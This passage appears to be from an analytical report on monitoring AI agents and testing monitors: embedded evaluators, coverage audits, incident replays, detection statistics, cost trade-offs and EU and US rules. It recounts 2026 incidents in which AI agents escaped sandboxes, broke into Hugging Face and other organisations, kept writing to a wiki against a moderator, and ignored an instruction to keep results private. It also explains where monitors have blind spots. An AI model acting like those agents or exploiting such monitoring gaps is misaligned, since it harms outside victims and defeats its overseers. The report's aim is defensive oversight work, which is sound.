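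The review with better access produced this more critical finding, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so access may not be the reason. Preparing for outside review can itself uncover failures, as it did with Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

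Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, starts in that tier. The tiers let Anthropic build trust gradually, but an evaluator who hopes for promotion has a reason not to annoy the company.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose a different one. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and has no legal power to stay.

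OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.
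- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The same article welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but Apollo's own announcement contains these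 terms.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, which may turn out to be true. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The researchers know the company well, but they also have a personal dispute with it.

### Confidentiality against independence

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public. A detailed account of a safeguard can help an attacker, customers' files are not the company's to publish, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry training methods to a rival. But the information a company most wants to protect can be essential evidence of risk. A change to a model's design may be both a valuable secret and the reason its chain of thought has become less informative.

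Measures against leaks differ in how much they harm an inspection. The companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators as they work, which would protect secrets but discourage staff from speaking openly. METR has instead asked for private interviews. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second. This would also reduce leaks but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. Anthropic's agreement takes a milder approach by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR staff.

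Redactions do limited damage if the evaluators can say that they happened and how they affect the conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows this, and bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The agreement is stricter about interviews, as Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

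Letting an organisation limit what inspectors examine threatens their independence more than letting it control the wording of their report. Readers who know that evidence was redacted can trust the conclusion less. But if the evaluators never examined a training run, they have no finding to redact, and readers may assume that the run was unremarkable.

Outsiders can have more say over what they inspect without learning many more secrets. OpenAI has agreed to open its largest reinforcement learning run to METR. It could also list its other large runs and let METR pick two at random, with the same limits on what information METR can take out of OpenAI. OpenAI would still protect the details of its training, but it would no longer know in advance every run METR would examine.

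An independent body could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a fund to which all the companies contribute, as in the Gujarat model. A company could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest, but it would have to give the body its reason. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do this work. If only four are qualified, a random draw is fairly predictable, and each evaluator will soon be assigned to the same company again, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

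## Testing whether the monitoring works

If an evaluator finds no alarms in a month of records, either nothing failed or the monitor missed a failure. The absence of alarms is more reassuring when the monitor is more sensitive. Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that an update has introduced a certain fault. If the monitor would detect the fault 90% of the time, a month without alarms lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would detect the fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

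Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of blindness to a failure. Blindness is structural if no available measurement could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable monitor exists but nobody has deployed it. Incidental blindness is much easier to fix, and a company can look for it without disturbing anyone.

### Comparing monitored activity with all activity

A coverage audit compares a list of everything the AI system did with a list of what the monitor examined. Like the reconciliation of counts described earlier, it looks for broken feeds, but it also looks for activity that nobody ever connected to the monitor.

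According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began in such a gap, although OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents.

If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, then:

overall sensitivity = coverage × sensitivity of the monitor

Outside researchers estimated last summer that monitoring coverage at OpenAI was 75–94%. At that coverage, a monitor with 90% sensitivity would find 68–85% of all failures if they were equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. But failures are often more common in unmonitored work. Suppose the invented agent service monitors 95% of its sessions, and the other 5% are experiments with the safeguards switched off. If those experiments account for 30 of the month's 50 unauthorised actions, the cheap check would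 run on only the other 20 and flag 18 of them, an overall sensitivity of 36%. A company should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of work, starting with any that runs without safeguards.

The list of all activity has to come from an independent source, as in an outside inspection. Bajaj cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as a warning. Staff logged and audited its figures but treated the system's own output as the truth, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches.

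### Replaying recorded incidents

In a replay, a company runs its current monitor on the records of an old incident to see when the alarm would have sounded. This doesn't involve the live service.

OpenAI replayed the July attack through the layered system it described in October. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, which Business Today reports was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune.

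Whether that is right depends on how much more than 30 hours' warning there would have been. The timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that agents ran commands inside a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers 44 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. A warning would have been in time for Modal's customer only if it came more than 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach.

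The replay also makes the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this attack. While reviewing old training records, staff had used what they learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour. A good result on the July records is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack. Diario TI notes that nobody independent has published a check of the replay.

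Even a fair replay leaves some things out:

- It can use only what somebody recorded. METR and Redwood Research found the first transcripts they received from OpenAI incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions that its staff were able to recover.
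- It gives no false-alarm rate unless the company also replays ordinary activity. In real use the alert might have arrived among dozens of others.
- It stops at the alert, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on it.

To guard against hindsight, a company can keep some incidents away from the people who build the monitor. It can freeze a version of the monitor, then replay only incidents that came to light afterwards or happened at other companies. It should mix these with harmless records and keep the alarm threshold it uses in practice.

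The September 2026 incident, which OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence in this respect, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to an event that hadn't happened. But it was another escape to the internet, the kind of failure OpenAI was watching for most closely after July, so the monitors may not work as well on less familiar kinds of failure.

Replay is also an easy way to compare monitors. OpenAI tests its own on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases than those based on the related models Terra and Luna. OpenAI concedes that the difference is partly because its staff wrote the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

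### Known failures in the review queue

A company can also test its reviewers by mixing records of known failures into the real cases they review. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The method measures how reviewers perform during ordinary work, including when they are tired or rushed.

Where a test case is inserted determines what it tests. In the running example's staged review, a test case added to the human reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, while one added at the start tests the whole chain. The two automatic stages together have a sensitivity of 81%, so about one in five test cases added at the start would never reach a person. If the company records which stage misses each test case, it learns which stage to repair.

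Inserting many test cases at once distorts the result. In this example, about 29% of the 140 cases people review each month are real failures. If the company added 29 test cases in one month, the share of failures would rise to 41%, and reviewers who find something in nearly every other case are likely to read more carefully than usual. Adding five test cases a month would barely change the queue, but the company would need six months to collect 29 results.

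Artificial cases can be easy to spot. Reviewers may notice an odd customer name or files with no history, and a monitoring model may pick up similar clues. Old incidents with the identifying details changed make better test cases than invented ones. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of test cases, so that a test never leads to a customer's account being suspended or enters the company's incident statistics.

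Staff should know that test cases exist, but not which ones they are. If managers punish reviewers for individual results, reviewers will probably start looking for test cases instead of failures.

The results of any such test mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass. In early work on testing monitors, METR (2026) used a monitor that gave each record of an agent's work a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers first set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. That rate is convenient for comparing monitors in research, but it would give the invented service about 50,000 false alarms a month. The company should test its cheap check at the 1% rate it uses.

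### Probability-of-detection curves

A single sensitivity figure hides the fact that some failures are easier to find than others. Engineers who inspect metal parts handle this with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. They prepare pieces with cracks of known sizes, mix in some sound pieces, and record which cracks the inspectors find. They then fit a curve to the hits and misses, commonly of this form:

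chance of detection = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln *a*)))

Here *a* is the crack size, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are constants fitted to the results. With *a* in millimetres, *b*₀ = 0 and *b*₁ = 2, inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 3 mm cracks.

The curve is an estimate from a limited number of trials, so engineers calculate its lower limit at 95% confidence. This limit might not reach 90% until 4 mm, and they would then quote 4 mm as the crack size that the inspection finds 90% of the time with 95% confidence. Inspectors will often find smaller cracks, but aircraft designers have to assume that a crack just under 4 mm may remain after the inspection, and make sure that the part can survive it until the next inspection.

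For an AI service, the number of affected sessions can replace crack size. By the sampling formula given earlier, reviewers who read a random 5% of sessions have about an even chance of finding a fault that affects 14 sessions, and a 90% chance if it affects 45. With a 0.2% sample, the fault would have to affect about 1,150 sessions for the same 90% chance. Managers may find it easier to decide whether they can accept an undetected fault in 1,150 sessions than to judge whether 0.2% is a reasonable rate.

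The severity of an action is less convenient to use than the size of a crack. Larger cracks are generally easier to see, but a serious unauthorised action may be harder to recognise than a trivial one. An agent that copies a customer database with ordinary commands may leave a less conspicuous record than one that clumsily deletes a temporary file. The company should therefore test each level of severity separately and publish the results side by side, rather than fit a curve that assumes detection improves with severity.

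### Why 29 detections are enough for 90%

Each level of severity needs at least 29 independent test cases to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's sensitivity is above 90%, and 29 are enough only if the monitor detects them all. A monitor with sensitivity *s* will detect all *n* cases with probability *s*^*n*. At 90% sensitivity and 29 cases, this is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, and it is smaller at lower sensitivities. With 28 cases it is 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

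| Sensitivity to support | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A monitor with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass the 29-case version of the test only 23% of the time, and one with 99% would pass about 75% of the time, so a failed test doesn't prove that a monitor is poor. The company can make the result less dependent on luck by planning a longer test that allows a few misses.

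Whoever runs the test must choose the number of cases in advance. If they repeat the 29-case test until the monitor passes, a monitor with exactly 90% sensitivity has a 21% chance of passing within five attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. Twenty-nine versions of the Hugging Face attack with different file names count as little more than one trial, because a monitor that detects one will probably detect them all. The cases should involve different tasks, tools and kinds of misbehaviour, and the result applies only to failures like those in the test. By the same formula, one detection in one trial, such as OpenAI's success in September, supports only the claim that sensitivity is above 5%.

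### Live exercises

In a live exercise, a team stages a harmless failure while the service is running and times each step of the response until somebody stops the failure. This is the most intrusive test, because it takes responders away from other work and may interrupt customers. It is also the only one that shows whether an alarm leads to action.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity evaluation and saw that the agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, other responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that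 response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The alert that finally exposed the attack came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI and took full control of one of its machines. Raising the alert 15 minutes sooner would have made little difference to the outcome.

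OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An exercise could test this rule by paging someone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and recording how long the decision takes. Because each exercise takes a lot of work, a company will run too few to estimate the monitoring's sensitivity, and should use them mainly to measure the response.

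Some live tests are small enough to run all the time. OpenAI is adding automated probers, which regularly try to get past a control to see whether it still works. It is also adding tripwires, such as a fake password that no legitimate task would require, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The pilot by METR and Redwood Research was a similar but larger exercise in which outsiders did the testing.

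An exercise can cause a real incident. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. The test should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the name invented for its fictional target happened to match a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the test and broke into it. Before an exercise starts, someone who didn't build the environment should try to reach outside systems from it, and the staged failure should be harmless even if the isolation fails.

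### How long detection took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 are well enough documented to show how long detection takes when nobody has planned a test.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, within about five days; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
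| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest case) | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents post messages on a German wiki | May | The wiki's moderator, by June | September |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | September | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | September |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert on 19 July, nine days after the breach, and the next day the two companies found that they were probably investigating the same event.

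The figure depends on when the failure began and who counts as a responsible person. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during earlier training runs, and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team noticed at the time. By that measure, OpenAI detected the problem almost at once but took nearly eight weeks to understand it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice. The account of those weeks is OpenAI's own, because Redwood Research and METR did not examine how the company had investigated.

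Anthropic's delay was longer, about three months for the earliest of the three cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) places the review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted it. Staff found all three cases within about a day of starting, so the evidence was already in the records and the blindness was, in Bajaj's terms, incidental. The fourth case, from January, did not surface until August.

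On the wiki, agents with permission only to read the internet found that they could also write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that they kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages, and that he restored the front page nine times. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* points out that the moderator caught this, as did four researchers who later went looking for such cases, but no automated check caught any of it.

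### Late detection and late reporting

A company can also detect a failure promptly and then keep quiet about it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published one day after making the connection. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the break-ins. It told the public three days after that. In both cases, nearly all the delay was in detecting the failure.

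In a contrasting case, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. By then the company had withdrawn the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use, so it must have known for some time.

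Better monitors shorten the time it takes to detect an incident, but not the time a company then takes to report it. That depends on the company's managers and the law, and the law may require little. Transformer cites the view that even the Hugging Face attack would not have been a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. California does require the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of their internal use of AI, but those reports are private and don't have to meet a minimum standard.

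Late reporting by one company can also delay detection at another. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had published what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have found the April break-in sooner.

### What the incidents share, and what is missing

The incidents in the table all happened during testing, training or other work where the company believed it had restricted what the AI could reach. Someone had relied on these restrictions and watched the AI less closely. Except in September, the first person to notice was an outsider or a staff member with a new reason to look. These are reasons to put monitors inside supposedly isolated environments first, where they also intrude least on customers.

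A list like this contains only failures that somebody found. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations Claude broke into had not noticed. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records, those two break-ins might never have become public, and the table would look better without them. The average delay in any such list is also too short, because the failures that have gone unnoticed longest are missing.

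A company can make a rough estimate of what it has missed if it has two independent ways of finding failures. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks:

estimated total = found by method A × found by method B / found by both

In the running example, staged monitoring finds about 40 real failures a month. If customers separately report ten failures in that month, and the monitoring found eight of them, it probably finds about 80% of all failures. The estimated total is then 40 / 0.8, or 50.

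The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous failures. This is likely, because an agent that deletes a folder will both trigger the monitor and annoy the customer. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither method could ever detect. Adding a random audit as another method helps with the first problem, because random selection doesn't favour conspicuous failures, but someone then has to read sessions that showed no sign of trouble.

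## Weighing sensitivity against intrusiveness

If people read sessions that showed no sign of trouble, they will find some failures that the monitor missed, but they will also open a great many harmless private conversations. To decide how many of these sessions to read, a company has to weigh the failures found against the intrusion on a common scale. Rao and colleagues list parts of this decision among the field's open questions, including how often to monitor, how to limit the burden on users, and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. A simple model of this trade-off can't settle these questions, but it shows what the answers depend on.

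### The expected cost of a monitoring design

The expected cost of monitoring for a month has three parts:

expected cost = C_m × missed failures + C_f × false alarms + C_i × cases watched

- C_m is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that the company would have prevented if it had noticed the failure. If the harm is complete before anyone could respond, C_m is close to zero, however bad the failure was.
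- C_f is the cost of a false alarm. It includes the reader's time, any interruption to the customer, and the privacy lost when a person opens a harmless session.
- C_i is the cost of watching one case before anyone knows whether it is suspicious. It includes computing, delay and the privacy lost when software reads the session.

Suppose that the evidence so far gives a session a probability *q* of containing a failure. If the company flags the session, it wastes C_f when the session is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_f. If it doesn't flag the session, the expected cost is *q* × C_m. Flagging is cheaper when:

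*q* × C_m > (1 − *q*) × C_f

Solving for *q* gives the threshold rule:

*q* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

In an invented example, a false alarm costs £25 (£20 of a reader's time and £5 for the user's lost privacy) and a miss costs £10,000. A person should read a session if its chance of containing a failure is above 25/10,025, or about 0.25%. A session flagged by the first-stage check has a 0.45% chance, so a person should read it if the company knows nothing else about it. If a second-stage reviewer also flags it, the chance rises to about 29%. If the reviewer dismisses it, the chance falls to about 0.045%, and the company should leave it unread.

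The rule depends only on how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, so the company doesn't need to put an exact value on either. Reading a session flagged by the lightweight check is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 220 times as bad as a false alarm. For a session chosen at random, a miss has to be more than 20,000 times as bad.

### Why intrusion needs its own term

C_i doesn't appear in the threshold rule because the software has to read a session before it can estimate the probability of failure, so the cost of watching is the same whether or not it raises a flag. A company that used only the threshold rule would treat watching as free. In the running example, the software reads a million sessions each month, of which 999,950 are harmless. At 2p each, watching all the sessions costs £20,000 a month, and the company has to decide separately whether finding the failures is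 worth that.

The three harms also fall on different people. False alarms burden reviewers and interrupted customers, intrusion affects every user, and misses often harm outsiders. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating such an agent at the time.

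The company that chooses the monitoring therefore bears only part of the harm that monitoring can cause or fail to prevent. It may monitor too much because users' lost privacy never appears in its accounts, or too little because strangers suffer most of the harm it misses. Writing down a price for each kind of harm doesn't remove this bias, but it gives people outside the company a number to challenge.

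### Three designs for the running example

The invented agent service could have people read a small random sample of 2,000 sessions a month, use the staged review described earlier, or have people read every session. The comparison below uses the prices above and these assumptions:

- A person takes half an hour to read a session and recognises 95% of the failures in it.
- Readers work from nine to five on weekdays, for about 140 hours a month each, and have enough colleagues to avoid a backlog.
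- The two automatic stages err independently. Together they cost 2p per session, including the privacy lost to software.
- Every failure that someone finds saves £10,000.
- Every harmless session that a person opens counts as a false alarm.

| | Small random sample | Staged review | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.2% | 77% | 95% |
| Failures found each month | about 0.1 | about 38 | 47 or 48 |
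| Sessions read by people | 2,000 | about 140 | 1,000,000 |
| Average detection delay | 15 hours for failures in the sample | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Effect on users | A person reads 1 session in 500 | Software reads every session, and a person reads about 1 in 7,000 | A person reads every session |
| Effect on staff | 1,000 hours, or about 7 people | 70 hours, or half of one person's time | 500,000 hours, or about 3,600 people |
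| Expected monthly cost | £549,000 | £138,000 | £25 million |

Without monitoring, the 50 failures would cost £500,000. The random sample therefore costs more than it saves by catching failures, though it can still be worth paying for as an audit.

Staged review is by far the cheapest, and most of the assumptions can change a good deal without altering that. For example, if the second stage passed on 1,000 harmless sessions instead of 100, the cost would rise only to about £160,000. Round-the-clock cover would add about £26,000 a month and cut the delay to under an hour, so it is worthwhile if faster detection saves about £700 more per failure.

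The price of letting software read a session does change the ranking. If it were above 38p instead of 2p, the company would do better not to monitor, and above 43p even the random sample would cost less than staged review. The company can't find the right figure in its own records, so it should ask its users.

Full reading is better value than staged review only if a missed failure costs more than about £2.8 million. Even then, readers would have to stay alert, and with 3,600 readers and 50 failures a month, each would see a failure only about once every six years. If their attention slipped and they recognised only 60% of failures, they would find 30 a month, fewer than staged review finds with half of one person's time.

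### An escalation ladder

The company doesn't have to watch every part of its service equally closely. It can monitor lightly by default and look more closely at one part for a limited time when the evidence justifies it. A ladder for the invented service might look like this:

| Level | What the company does | When it moves up a level | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses staged review for all sessions | People confirm three failures in one week in the same kind of task | None |
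| 2 | Has the reviewing model read every session of that kind and keeps the full traces | Engineers still don't know the cause after three days | 14 days |
| 3 | Has people read every session of that kind | Failures continue, and managers suspend that kind of task | 7 days |

When the time limit expires, monitoring returns to level 1 and the company deletes the extra records, except those it needs as evidence. Continuing the closer monitoring requires a new written reason and approval from someone outside the team. The return has to be automatic because a manager may be blamed for the next failure after ending close monitoring, but won't be blamed for the privacy lost by continuing it.

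In the earlier example, all 50 of the service's monthly failures came from one rare kind of task with 200 sessions a month. People would confirm three of these failures within about two and a half days. At level 3, they would then read all the task's sessions, about 46 a week, which would take 23 hours. A quarter of these sessions contain failures, a hundred times the 0.25% threshold, so reading them all is easy to justify.

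If the same number of failures were spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, chance alone would trigger level 2 only about once every two years. If one confirmed failure were enough to trigger it, at least one kind of task would be at level 2 nearly all the time. Because a team under pressure can find a reason to read almost anything, the company should write the triggers before it needs them.

### Failures that are too fast for escalation

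If an agent permanently deletes a customer's database within seconds, any flag comes too late, and the ladder can only help prevent the next deletion. Participants in a NIST workshop similarly warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The table above counts every detection as saving £10,000, which is too optimistic for such failures. If ten of the 50 failures were permanent deletions, staged review would find about eight of them too late, and its monthly cost would rise from £138,000 to about £215,000.

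The company needs a control that acts before the deletion. Suppose the agent tries to delete data permanently in 2,000 sessions a month, including those ten. Asking the user to confirm each deletion might cost £1 of the user's time, which makes the threshold for asking 1/10,001, or 0.01%. The chance that a deletion is unauthorised is 0.5%, so the company should ask every time. The requests would cost about £2,000 a month and could prevent up to £100,000 of harm. If users approved half of the unauthorised deletions without reading the request, the requests would still prevent £50,000.

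Confirmation exposes nothing to the company's staff. Restricting what the agent can delete is even less intrusive, and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them can turn a permanent loss into a temporary one. These controls should be in place at level 1, because nobody has time to add them after an alarm.

### Legal duties and limits in the European Union

European law sets both a minimum and a maximum for monitoring. The minimum comes from the EU's AI Act, which applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in employment, education and border management. Article 72, in *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on these systems' performance throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Providers must have a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and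 its risks, so they don't have to take every possible measurement.

The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan. Spain's AI regulator has already published its own guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide combines continuous measurement and automatic alerts with periodic tests of accuracy and performance, and recommends basic training for the people who supervise the system.

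Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate. Monitoring under Article 72 must show that a system still meets the Act's high-risk requirements, so it has little to assess until those requirements apply, regardless of when the article formally takes effect. Systems already in service on those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

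Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so the later dates matter for it too. Before the postponement, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the guidelines on this article to take effect in August 2026. They objected that the draft assumed a single system would cause each incident. In Germany's fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination, so a provider that watched only its own algorithm might have seen nothing wrong.

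The Commission has meanwhile questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

The upper limit on data collection comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the AI Act provision that leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions. The GDPR requires a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data. A company may collect only the data it needs for that purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore doesn't give a provider general permission to store every conversation in case it becomes useful.

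The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, makes an exception for bias. Companies may use especially sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias in an AI system, but only if this is strictly necessary and they record why other data would not be enough. A company could sensibly apply the same test before it moves up the escalation ladder, by writing down why it can't answer the question with less intrusive signals.

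### The October 2026 practices in the United States

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents with AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. On 20 October, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

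The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through malicious instructions. This helps investigators study an agent's own behaviour, but an organisation monitoring a live service still needs to catch both kinds of incident, since deleting a database does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it.

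Some of the preparations resemble the escalation ladder. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, software to enforce it, and criteria for rating an incident's severity. They also want companies to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and to be able to stop it quickly. These measures suit the fast failures that escalation can't prevent.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend detecting incidents by monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They also recommend keeping the monitors and logs out of AI agents' reach. After an incident, the company should automatically stop the affected agent's work and pause similar agents. Before a restart, it should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. If the incident happened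 during training, the recovery must not make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. If the monitor in a customer service failed for one hour a month and the company stopped all work each time, it would interrupt about 1,400 sessions on average, nearly all of them harmless. Stopping only irreversible actions would be much less disruptive.

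The agencies also recommend preserving whatever logs, agent reasoning and rejected tool calls an investigation needs. This can conflict with a company's duty to limit the personal data it keeps. National Law Review advises companies to resolve the conflict before an incident by deciding which records to keep and for how long. It also expects the recommended practices, which are currently voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

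TechRadar criticises the agencies for leaving out identity records, which show the accounts and credentials that an agent used. The system that the agent contacts writes these records, so they don't depend on the agent's own report of its work. They can also be less intrusive than a transcript, because they show which account opened a file without repeating what the user told the agent. The Mitiga executive who makes this criticism has a commercial interest in the subject, because Mitiga is a security company, but the point is sound.

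### How closely to monitor the most capable systems

The cost model gives one reason to watch the most capable systems more closely. If a miss cost £10 million instead of £10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.00025%. Even a session that the cheap check didn't flag has a 0.0005% chance of containing a failure, so the rule would favour reading every session.

More capable agents can also combine individually harmless steps into a dangerous plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an agent that retrieves a paper, queries a database and suggests an experiment. The article therefore recommends recording the agent's goal, changes of plan, tool calls and requests for more access, which reveal much more than a single answer does.

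AI companies increasingly rely on AI monitors to oversee the agents they use internally, and often build the monitors from their own models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators test whether these monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent acting against the company. Their organisation, Apollo Research, carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from the proposal. Still, a company has good reason to want an outside test when its monitor and agent may share weaknesses.

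Most uses of a capable model, however, are ordinary work, and a biologist, a lawyer or a patient may have good reasons for asking about sensitive subjects. Homeland Security News Wire warns that treating routine biomedical questions as suspicious would impair legitimate research and push it towards less accountable tools. If dangerous users moved to those tools too, closer monitoring could reduce the failures the company sees without making anyone safer. The stored records would also be a valuable target for thieves, and the article recommends limits on how long companies keep them and who can read them.

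More monitoring also doesn't help if people fail to act on the results, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. So if a failure would be very harmful, that is a better reason to add independent automatic checks and restrict what the agent can do than to have people read everything.

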